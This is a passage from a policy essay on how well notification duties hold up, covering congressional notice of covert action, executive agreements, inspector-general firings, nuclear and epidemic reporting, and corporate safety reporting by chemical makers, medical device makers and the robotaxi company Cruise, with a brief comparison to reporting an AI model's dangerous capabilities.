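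The lawyers therefore read the phrase as requiring notice once the president judges that disclosure will not interfere with the operation's success. This reading gave him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. A separate law on intelligence spending, read literally, could require advance notice whenever the CIA drew on its contingency fund. The lawyers concluded that a president who was withholding notice of an operation could also withhold notice of the spending.

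A serious weakness of this reading is that it ties the deadline to an operation's success, so an operation that keeps failing never has to be reported. The arms sales repeatedly failed to free all the hostages. Carter's CIA director had testified in 1980 that the executive should generally tell Congress about long-running activities when they began. In the opinion, the lawyers replied that "generally" left room for exceptions, and that a strict rule for long projects would push presidents towards quick military action over slow diplomacy. They admitted in a footnote that they had worked under urgent time pressure and had not tried to weigh every argument on both sides.

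According to a Reagan Library document, the investigating committees proposed that presidents notify Congress before an operation except in rare cases, and never later than 48 hours after approving a finding. The executive branch resisted this for four years. In a National Security Council memo, *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, Rostow (1989) summarised a draft reply by William Barr, who by then headed the office that had written the 1986 opinion. Barr's draft interpreted the opinion more mildly, saying a president could withhold notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to life, until they ended, but it still set no limit on how long the delay could last.

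### The rewrites of 1991 and 2010

In 1990 Bush became the first president to veto an intelligence authorisation bill, because of its reforms. Conner records in *Intelligence Oversight* that Bush signed a nearly identical bill on 14 August 1991. The new law prohibited retroactive findings and findings that authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. A finding now had to be in writing, name the agencies taking part and state whether outsiders would be involved. These requirements responded to specific abuses in Iran-Contra.

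Congress wanted a rule requiring presidents to notify it within 48 hours, but did not get one. The 48-hour limit applies instead to written findings. When a president has to act too fast to prepare a finding, he must produce one within 48 hours of the decision. The deadline for telling Congress is still "in a timely fashion".

House and Senate negotiators wrote in their report that they took this to mean "within a few days". Bush replied by letter that he expected to give notice within a few days in the rare cases where he had not given it beforehand, and that he would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. The negotiators conceded that they could not rule this out by statute. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee for CIA director, made a firmer commitment than the law required, saying he would contemplate resigning if an administration withheld notice for more than a few days.

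In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the intelligence committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit briefings to the Gang of Eight. The White House threatened a veto and the House gave way. The 2010 law instead required presidents to explain limited notice in writing and revisit the decision after 180 days. At that point, a president can comply by sending all the committees' members a statement of why they still cannot see the finding.

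In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether presidents had limited Gang of Eight notices to the cases the law intended, whether they had given the required reasons, or whether the eight members had ever decided to inform the full committees. For most of the duty's history, outsiders cannot estimate the rate of compliance, even roughly.

### What a briefed member could do

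After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. Until the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, his administration briefed only a few members of Congress about it.

One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. After a briefing in July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show the matter to an aide. He told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The programme continued while he kept a sealed copy of the letter, which he published after the newspaper's story.

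Jane Harman, his counterpart in the House, complained more generally in a 2006 letter to Bush that members who attended such briefings could not take notes, ask their lawyers or discuss the subject with colleagues on their own committee. These members can object to the briefer or the president and press the party leaders to act. To cut the programme's funding, though, they would have to persuade colleagues who do not know it exists. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but disclosing a secret programme there could end a member's career and might endanger people.

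Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who received these briefings, thought claims of such helplessness were exaggerated. He told a newspaper in 2009 that he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. His example shows that a determined member with access to the president could have some influence, but Hoekstra, unlike Rockefeller, belonged to the president's party.

The CIA's interrogation programme followed a similar course. The agency began using waterboarding and other harsh methods on a prisoner in August 2002 and first briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees that September. It did not tell the rest of the Senate committee until September 2006, hours before Bush announced the programme on television. In February 2003 Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel to ask whether the White House had approved the methods as a matter of policy. She also urged the agency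 not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations, but it destroyed them in 2005.

When the briefings became an issue in 2009, nobody could settle what the CIA had told members. Nancy Pelosi, one of the first to be briefed, said officials had told her they were not using waterboarding, but the CIA's records indicated otherwise. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee, checked the agency's list of his briefings against the notebooks where he logged his daily movements and found three of the four dates were wrong. The ban on notes protected the secret but also removed the evidence that the CIA had done its duty.

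The law may not have allowed such narrow briefings. In a 2009 post, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Dennis Blair, the new director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that neither programme was a covert action, so the Gang of Eight procedure should not have applied to either. But Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that the interrogation programme "began life as a covert action".

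For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials often brief only the four committee leaders, a practice that appears in no statute but that the committees have come to accept. The deadline for written notice of such work is also weak. Under the intelligence agencies' own directive, an agency has 14 days from its "final determination" that an activity is reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). An agency therefore cannot miss the deadline while it is still deciding whether the activity is reportable.

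### Calling an operation military

Notice of a covert action can be limited to eight members of Congress, and an operation labeled military can fall outside the covert action law altogether. The 1991 definition of covert action exempts "traditional military activities" and routine support for them, but Congress did not define the phrase. The negotiators' report described operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, where the government will acknowledge its overall role, though individual acts can remain secret.

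After 2001 the armed forces and the CIA increasingly did similar work in the same places. The Defense Department called some of its secret activity, including close reconnaissance of targets, "operational preparation of the environment", meaning groundwork for a possible future operation. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the department used this label wherever there was "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". Such activities often escaped the intelligence committees' oversight, and the House committee doubted that the defence committees could oversee work outside their remit.

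The department had a reasonable case in some of these disputes. Soldiers have always scouted ahead of a battle, and requiring a presidential finding for every patrol would be absurd. Congress accepted this argument for computer operations in 2018 by declaring that secret military activity in cyberspace counts as traditional military activity. Its negotiators complained that executive officials had "squandered years" debating the question while the military lost room to act.

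Congress is still told about some operations labelled military. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a raid to kill or capture a particular person, and officials brief those committees on cyber operations every quarter. These deadlines are firmer than "timely". But when work is relabelled as military, notice generally comes after the event and goes to different committees, and the president does not have to sign a finding. An overseer who sees only one set of reports cannot tell how much work has moved to the other.

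### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

The recent strikes on Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president were military operations that President Trump announced himself, so the covert action law did not require notice of them. The War Powers Resolution applied instead, including its requirement to consult Congress beforehand. Presidents still use the Gang of Eight as a convenient list of people to tell about large military secrets, and the Trump administration's use of it indicates how much protection the custom offers.

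American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. Republican leaders in both chambers knew in advance. The White House said it called Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, shortly before the strikes but did not reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, until afterwards. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a member of the Gang of Eight, said he learned of the strikes from social media.

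In October 2025, Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorised CIA operations in Venezuela. When American forces seized Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, the administration told congressional leaders only after the raid had begun. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said this kind of mission did not allow advance notice. Trump said Congress tended to leak.

Before the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the administration did use the full list. The White House press secretary said that Rubio had called all eight members and reached seven. That was better than the notice Himes got the previous June, but members who hear of an attack shortly before it starts cannot do much about it. The three cases differ mainly because the administration chose differently each time.

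### Do the committees leak?

The argument for narrow notice is strongest when lives depend on secrecy. In January 1980, six Americans and the Canadians hiding them would have been in grave danger if word of their escape plan had reached Tehran. Eight people are easier to trust with a secret than two full committees and their staff. There is also Bayh's practical argument that a president who can tell a few people may be less tempted to tell nobody.

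Republican members of the Iran-Contra inquiry thought the White House had good reason to worry about leaks of sensitive secrets. Their minority report, held by the National Security Archive, cited "legitimate frustration" with the leaks but blamed both Congress and the executive branch for them.

Congress has leaked confidential information. Testimony about Angola from a closed Senate session in 1975 reached the New York Times the next day, and a House committee's secret report on the CIA reached a television journalist in 1976. In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy admitted letting a reporter see a draft Senate Intelligence Committee report, and he gave up his seat on the committee. In 2018 a court sentenced the committee's former security director to prison for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

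Executive officials leak as well. North told the Iran-Contra hearings that members of Congress had disclosed details of the 1985 interception of an Egyptian airliner carrying hijackers, and *Newsweek* then revealed that North had been one of its sources. A Justice Department lawyer later said he had alerted the *New York Times* to the warrantless surveillance. In March 2025 the defence secretary posted the timing of strikes on Yemen in a group chat to which the national security adviser had mistakenly added a journalist.

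Nobody has published a comparison of how often each group leaks for every secret it holds, which would settle the matter. The known cases support limiting who is briefed on a rescue that is days away. They give much less support to keeping a programme from the committees for four years, as Bush did with surveillance, when many executive officials and telephone company employees already knew about it.

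### What worked

The committees have had the most influence through money. Each year they propose how much the intelligence agencies may spend, and the details are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The government's request for 2026 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A president can start a covert action with the CIA's contingency fund without asking Congress, but the executive generally has to ask Congress every year to refill the fund. Congress therefore normally has a chance to refuse to pay for an operation that lasts.

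This yearly cycle makes agencies return to Congress even when they have nothing they want to report. But it depends on Congress passing the bill, and none became law between December 2004 and October 2010. In 2009, the Federation of American Scientists' *Report on Intelligence Oversight in the 110th Congress* called the gap a significant handicap for the committees, which had used the bills to change the agencies' powers and add reporting requirements.

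Oversight also worked better when committees could send staff to investigate. In 1984 senators heard that weapons for Afghan rebels were disappearing on the way. The CIA strenuously objected to an inspection, but a committee staff member went to Pakistan and traced the supply line. Rockefeller could not have sent anyone to investigate the surveillance programme.

Objections from Congress have sometimes stopped or changed covert operations. In 1983 the Reagan administration dropped a CIA plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the committees opposed it, according to press reports at the time. *Time* reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Pelosi and others in Congress protested. Pelosi was then one of the Gang of Eight, so even the narrowest form of notice can work when a member understands the issue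 without expert help and objects before the operation starts. There may be more such cases, since plans abandoned after a private complaint usually stay secret.

Notifying the full committees has not guaranteed a challenge either. An article republished by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights described the CIA's programme to arm Syrian rebels as fatally flawed. Its author found no evidence in investigative reports and memoirs about the programme that either committee had used its powers to stop or seriously change it.

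Congress has also left some of its other powers unused. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece from mid-2026, criticised members for accepting Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte did not have to answer the Senate committee's questions at a confirmation hearing before taking charge of the agencies that must keep the committees informed.

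## Do other duties on governments to report show the same pattern?

Presidents resisted the duties to report war and covert action partly because an honest report could end the operation, so it is hard to tell how far those duties would have eroded without that resistance. Other notification duties put different pressures on the reporter. The State Department loses almost nothing by sending Congress a routine agreement with Kazakhstan about geology. A president who dismisses a government watchdog has to warn the people most likely to object. A government that tells its neighbours about an epidemic can expect them to close their borders.

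### Executive agreements

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but an executive agreement, which binds the United States just as firmly under international law, usually needs no approval once officials have negotiated it. Well over 90% of American international agreements since the late 1930s have been executive agreements. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began to uncover military aid and base agreements that Congress had not known about, and in 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act. It required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. Secret agreements could be sent to two committees instead of the whole Congress.

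Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith carried out the first systematic check on compliance in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020). They sued the State Department for the one-page memos it attaches to each agreement it reports. The department released 5,689 and certified them as its complete unclassified record from January 1989 to January 2017. The researchers compared the memos with three databases of agreements. The fullest was HeinOnline, a commercial service whose collection owed most to Igor Kavass, a law librarian. His years of extracting agreements from the State Department and the National Archives had in effect provided an independent way to detect unreported ones.

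HeinOnline held the text of 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. Not all of them were reportable, so the researchers examined a random sample of 92. About 20% of the sample were treaties, 9% were nonbinding, 2% implemented other agreements, and perhaps another 20% were too minor to count. Excluding all four groups still leaves roughly 1,000 agreements, and the researchers estimated that officials should have reported well over a thousand.

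The department may have reported some of these and lost the paperwork. For example, officials said they had misfiled the memo for the 2014 security agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. The study therefore can't fully separate failures to report from failures to keep records.

Lateness is easier to establish because the department recorded it. From 2006 to 2013 it marked about 40% of the agreements on its public list as late. It blamed its own staff for 290 of the 643 late reports and the Defense Department for 142.

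The pattern of missing memos suggests neglect rather than concealment. If officials had been hiding agreements, the gaps should have clustered in sensitive subjects, but 17% of defence agreements had no memo, compared with 45% of those on finance, trade and investment. In those areas, the US Trade Representative's office had its own approval process and treated it as an alternative to the Act. The comparison leaves out classified agreements, where the temptation to conceal would be greatest. Hathaway and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers, who also blamed accidental omission, though some had reason to prefer an innocent explanation. The treaty office had only two lawyers at one point in the early 2000s, and at another point a lawyer there discovered that nobody had sent Congress any classified agreements for at least a couple of years.

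Hollis (2026), a law professor who once worked in the treaty office, writes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that officials make their careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them is thankless administrative work.

Congress neglected its side too. About 17% of the memos cited no statute or earlier agreement that could plausibly have authorised the deal, though three-quarters of those also cited the president's constitutional powers. None of the congressional staff the researchers interviewed had ever checked a citation. They had many other subjects to cover and relied on outsiders to flag problems, but outsiders could not see the memos.

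Congress tried several times to repair the law. In 1977 it gave agencies 20 days to pass their agreements to the State Department. In 1978 it required the president to explain late reports every year, but that requirement lapsed in 2000 under the 1995 repeal of routine reports. Congress also used its strongest tool, control over spending. For 1988 and 1989 it barred spending on any agreement that the department had not sent within 60 days, until it received the text. It did so again from 2005 to 2007, after learning that the department had failed to send more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997. The second ban overlapped with the years in which 40% of reports were late, so it evidently brought no lasting improvement.

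### The 2022 reform

Governments can also avoid a duty to report binding agreements by making nonbinding ones. This is a form of relabelling that changes the document itself as well as its description. Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known major nonbinding arrangement. According to Just Security, agencies could conclude such arrangements without even the State Department knowing.

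In December 2022 Congress rewrote the Act. The State Department must now report every month instead of within 60 days, and must report each agreement when officials conclude it and again when it takes effect. Agencies have 15 days to send the department the texts of their agreements. The department must cite the legal authority for each agreement and publish most agreements within 120 days. The reporting duty also covers nonbinding instruments that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy.

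That phrase leaves a lot to the reporter's judgement, but Congress added a way round it. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can make a nonbinding instrument reportable by requesting it in writing, without a vote. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes how the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, then in the minority, used this power in April 2025 to demand the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States. The secretary of state supplied the diplomatic notes in the next month's report.

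A large exemption covers nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* notes that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements when the same three scholars sued for them.

The reform also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to check compliance every three years for nine years. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the first of these audits, found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025 and was late with 90 of them (29%). The late ones were on average 2.3 monthly reports behind. The department met the publication deadline only about 53% of the time, though it eventually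 published about 86% of what it should have.

The late rate fell from 40% under a 60-day deadline to 29% under a monthly one, and some of the improvement is probably real. But GAO could measure lateness only among the agreements the department had reported. The department asks agencies to reply to its monthly request only if they have a nonbinding instrument to declare, so it cannot distinguish an agency with nothing to report from one that ignored the request. Congress had also ordered the department to give its staff a way to report suspected breaches, but the department had not done so by May 2026.

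GAO recommended that agencies periodically confirm they had sent everything. According to Hollis, the department objected that this would be unreasonable and perhaps unlawful, and that nobody had asked for anything similar on its 500 or so other mandatory reports. He thinks the Act's history justifies the new requirement. A short confirmation would take little effort, and if an agency had left something out, an identifiable person would have made a false statement.

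The audit ended just as compliance got worse. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the department abruptly stopped posting agreements in July 2025, when it was cutting staff, and later resumed only partially. This is one party's account, since Anderson is an editor at Lawfare, a national security publication that sued in March 2026 to enforce the publication rule. By September 2026 the department had partly caught up, and had published its statements of legal authority for every month up to July. The lapse doesn't fit neatly under either neglect or resistance. The lawyers who handle the agreements may have been doing their best, as Anderson, who used to work with them, believes, but their political superiors had chosen to leave fewer people to do the work.

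On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg let most of the suit proceed, allowing the claims about specific agreements but dismissing a broader claim about future compliance. In his opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), he held that a publisher suffers a real injury when the government withholds documents that a statute entitles the public to see. Members of Congress who sued over wars mostly failed to get this far. The Case-Zablocki Act now requires the government to give the information it covers to the public as well as to Congress, which gives people outside government grounds to sue.

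### Notice before firing an inspector general

Inspectors general, like the one who helped expose the veterans' waiting lists, audit and investigate federal agencies from within. A president may dismiss them, but since 2008 has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons.

In his first term, President Trump gave the notice but few reasons. In April 2020, for example, he told Congress that he would remove Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, in 30 days because he had lost confidence in him, and he put Atkinson on leave immediately. In response, Congress restricted that use of leave in 2022 and required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reports.

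On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. According to TribLive, the White House sent each of them the same two-sentence email, which mentioned "changing priorities". It had not told Congress beforehand. The administration could not relabel a dismissal as something else, so it claimed that a president can remove these officials without showing cause and need not wait 30 days.

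Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. Courts generally order reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She added that Trump could give notice and remove them again a month later, Spector reported for Reuters. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Government Executive (2025).

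The delay mattered because the Senate was considering replacements for two of the plaintiffs, including the inspector general for veterans' affairs, while the case was pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

The judge's reasoning would make sense for a notice meant to protect the official, but Congress created this one mainly to give its members a month to ask why the president wanted a watchdog removed. Congress lost that month on all 17 dismissals, and it was not a party to the case. The law gave it no remedy of its own, and the president's party held the majority in both chambers.

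The stricter 2022 wording may have made open violations more likely. Under the older rule, a president could comply with a line about lost confidence. Under the new one, he had to either write 17 specific explanations that others could check or ignore the law, and ignoring it turned out to have few consequences.

### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials traced the radiation to the Soviet Union and asked about it, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

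Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but sets no deadline in hours. The duty applies when an actual or likely release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it meets that threshold. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. If a state fails to report, others can negotiate, seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of arbitration and the Court when it joins the treaty.

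Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake. Neighbouring countries later complained about the quality of the information, especially in April, when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea with almost no warning. The tsunami was on live television, so Japan could not have hidden the accident even if it had wanted to.

The treaty came under more strain in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The amounts were harmless at that distance, and no government reported a release. In 2019 Olivier Masson, of France's nuclear safety institute, and dozens of colleagues traced the cloud to the southern Urals and concluded that it probably came from Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been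 an accident there. Even if Masson and his colleagues are right, Russia may not have broken the treaty, because the duty to report arguably doesn't cover a plume too weak to hurt anybody abroad. Russia's neighbours learned of this near miss from their own instruments.

### Epidemics and the first weeks of COVID-19

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. States rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. Until then, the regulations had required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries must now report any event that may be an international public health emergency. Officials assess whether an outbreak's impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Countries must report an outbreak that meets at least two of these criteria, and must always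 report a few diseases, including SARS.

The state then has to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finishing its own assessment, so it can decide when the 24 hours begin. American intelligence agencies can similarly decide when their 14 days begin.

The drafters anticipated that governments might not report, so the WHO may act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours, but the WHO has no power to inspect or punish.

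Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in the last week of December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent internal notices, which leaked online within hours. ProMED, a network of volunteers who circulate reports of outbreaks, passed the news to its subscribers that night. The next day the commission published a bulletin describing 27 cases.

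The WHO first heard of the outbreak from these public sources. Its office in China found the bulletin on the commission's website, and its headquarters picked up ProMED's alert. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, also wrote that day to ask about the cases. On 1 January the WHO asked China for verification. China replied on 3 January, a day late, and listed 44 patients. The WHO's early account suggested that the Chinese authorities had reported the outbreak to it, and it corrected this in June 2020.

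The information lost in the following weeks did more damage than the few days' delay in reporting a handful of pneumonia cases, a cluster that Wuhan had announced publicly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new virus by the first days of January, but the outside world got the genome only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. The Associated Press reported that the national disease control centre registered no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals. Local officials were holding their annual political meetings for part of that time. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating the Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. On 20 January China confirmed that it did, and on 30 January the WHO declared an emergency.

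The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for the WHO's member states, recommended in 2021 that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. The amendments that states agreed to in 2024 did not give the WHO that power.

### How the cases compare

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient's remedy | Pressure on the reporter | Outcome |
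|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreements | Any binding agreement other than a treaty; since 2023, significant nonbinding ones | 60 days; monthly since 2023 | Congress can withhold money | Little, apart from workload | Late and missing reports for decades |
| Firing an inspector general | Removal from office | 30 days beforehand | None in the statute | Wish to act without a fight | Thin reasons in 2020, open breach in 2025 |
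| Nuclear accident | Release that could matter to another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Negotiation; arbitration or a court if both sides accept it | Blame, and military secrecy | Prompt notice in 2011; none in 2017 |
| Disease outbreak | Event that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO can ask questions and use other sources | Lost trade and travel; local politics | Outside sources first in 2019, then partial reports |

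The Case-Zablocki record does not look like erosion, because the share of late reports has gone up and down: 25% in 1978, 13.5% between 1993 and 1999, about 40% between 2006 and 2013, and 29% after the reform. Unlike the War Powers Resolution, the Act had no 60-day limit with consequences. The State Department also had a reason to like the law, since it gave the department leverage over other agencies that wanted to make their own deals. Mostly, the department lacked staff, and Congress had no one who would notice a missing report.

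South Africa is the clearest exception among governments with something to lose. On 24 November 2021 it told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later called Omicron, within days of its scientists spotting it. Britain suspended flights from the region the next day and dozens of countries followed, although the health regulations discourage restrictions that go further than the risk requires. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants. South African scientists had shared virus sequences openly throughout the pandemic, so reporting was already a habit. The government would also have struggled to keep the variant secret for long, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had already posted sequences of it.

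## Do duties on companies to report danger hold up better?

Some duties on companies have lasted better than duties on governments, as one might expect. A company cannot argue, as presidents do, that the Constitution lets it keep a secret, and a regulator can fine it, prosecute it or take away its licence. Nuclear plants and aviation staff report a steady stream of faults and near misses, most of which hurt nobody. But chemical makers, medical device makers and a robotaxi company have all withheld or delayed information they owed a regulator. Banks, by contrast, send far more reports than investigators can follow up.

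### The studies in chemical makers' files

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the closest existing match to a duty to report an AI model's dangerous capabilities. It requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately" tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. A study that finds tumours in rats can be enough, even if no person has been hurt, and often only the company and the laboratory it hired know about the study.

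By 1990 the EPA had learned from enforcement cases that some companies were not reporting such results. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains how they justified this. They weighed each worrying result against everything else they knew about the chemical, in what they called a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, and decided the risk was not real. Some dismissed a result because they believed nobody was exposed to the chemical. Careful scientists normally weigh all the evidence, and some of these companies probably acted in good faith. But the EPA wanted to see the findings and weigh them itself. It told companies that they would usually have evidence that reasonably supports a conclusion before they had proof, and that for cancer and birth defects they should consider reporting at once without further evaluation.

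The companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that the penalties were so high that it was dangerous to search their old files for reportable studies. The EPA denied changing its interpretation but responded to the complaint about penalties by offering a one-time amnesty. A company that signed up would audit its files, hand over whatever it should have reported, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A senior official had to certify that the final list was complete. Companies that didn't sign up still faced the ordinary penalties.

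The $1 million cap on penalties gave companies with the most unreported studies the strongest reason to hand over everything. A company reached the cap after submitting 167 animal studies, and any further studies added nothing to its penalty. EPA (1991) later let companies with large volumes of records apply for more time if they had already begun submitting studies.

Companies sent in thousands of studies that they should have reported earlier, so the EPA had been missing at least that many under a law that was then about fifteen years old. The amnesty does not show exactly why companies came forward, because the EPA simultaneously reduced the penalties, clarified the rule and threatened companies that stayed out.

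A smaller case also suggests that limiting the penalty helps. After the EPA accused Hewlett-Packard of chemical violations in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other sites under a deal that capped its total liability for the audit at $600,000. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

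The amnesty did not bring in every overdue report. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont learned from blood tests that PFOA, which it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. It did not tell the EPA then or during the amnesty ten years later. The EPA found out in 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont for a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sent regulators company documents he had obtained through the lawsuit.

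DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. EPA (2005) announced a penalty of $10.25 million, the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and DuPont agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e), and the unreported information dated from 1981 to 2004. DuPont's profit in 2005 was about $2 billion, so the penalty equaled less than two days of profit.

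### Late reports on medical devices

A medical device manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how often companies met that deadline. They compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report, for 4,432,548 reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the main results.

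| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the manufacturer gave a missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The researchers could show that companies filed about 600,000 reports late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. The journal's announcement gave a total of more than 1.2 million, but that includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

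Like GAO's audit of international agreements, the study could measure lateness only in reports that eventually arrived. It may also make some companies that corrected their records look worse than those that never checked. BD, a maker of infusion pumps and one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million service records, which it undertook after an inspection in March 2020. MedTech Dive also describes how Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists found that Philips had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA.

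The FDA itself hid many reports. From 1997 it let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of reporting each event. These Alternative Summary Reports did not appear in its public database, so surgeons, patients and outside researchers did not see them. In 2016, according to Kaiser Health News, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a hidden one.

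The agency ended the programme in June 2019, after press investigations. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* says the agency released more than 6 million reports, roughly doubling the number open to the public. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren defended the programme's purpose, saying it had let FDA staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. That is a reasonable aim for an agency that receives more than a million reports a year, but the programme also kept reports from outsiders who might have noticed that a familiar problem was becoming more common. The FDA still accepts quarterly summaries, though now only for malfunctions, and it publishes them.

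### Cruise's missing sentence

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had required companies since 2021 to report such crashes within one day and to describe what happened before, during and after. Cruise filed on time, but its account ended when the car first stopped and so left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the ten-day update also left it out, and that Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

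Cruise had given NHTSA a complete video on 3 October, the day after the crash. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* adds that Cruise employees tried to play the video for NHTSA staff that morning. The part showing the dragging did not play, and the employees did not mention the dragging. NHTSA therefore had the crucial evidence within a day, but Cruise's written report gave the agency no reason to look for it.

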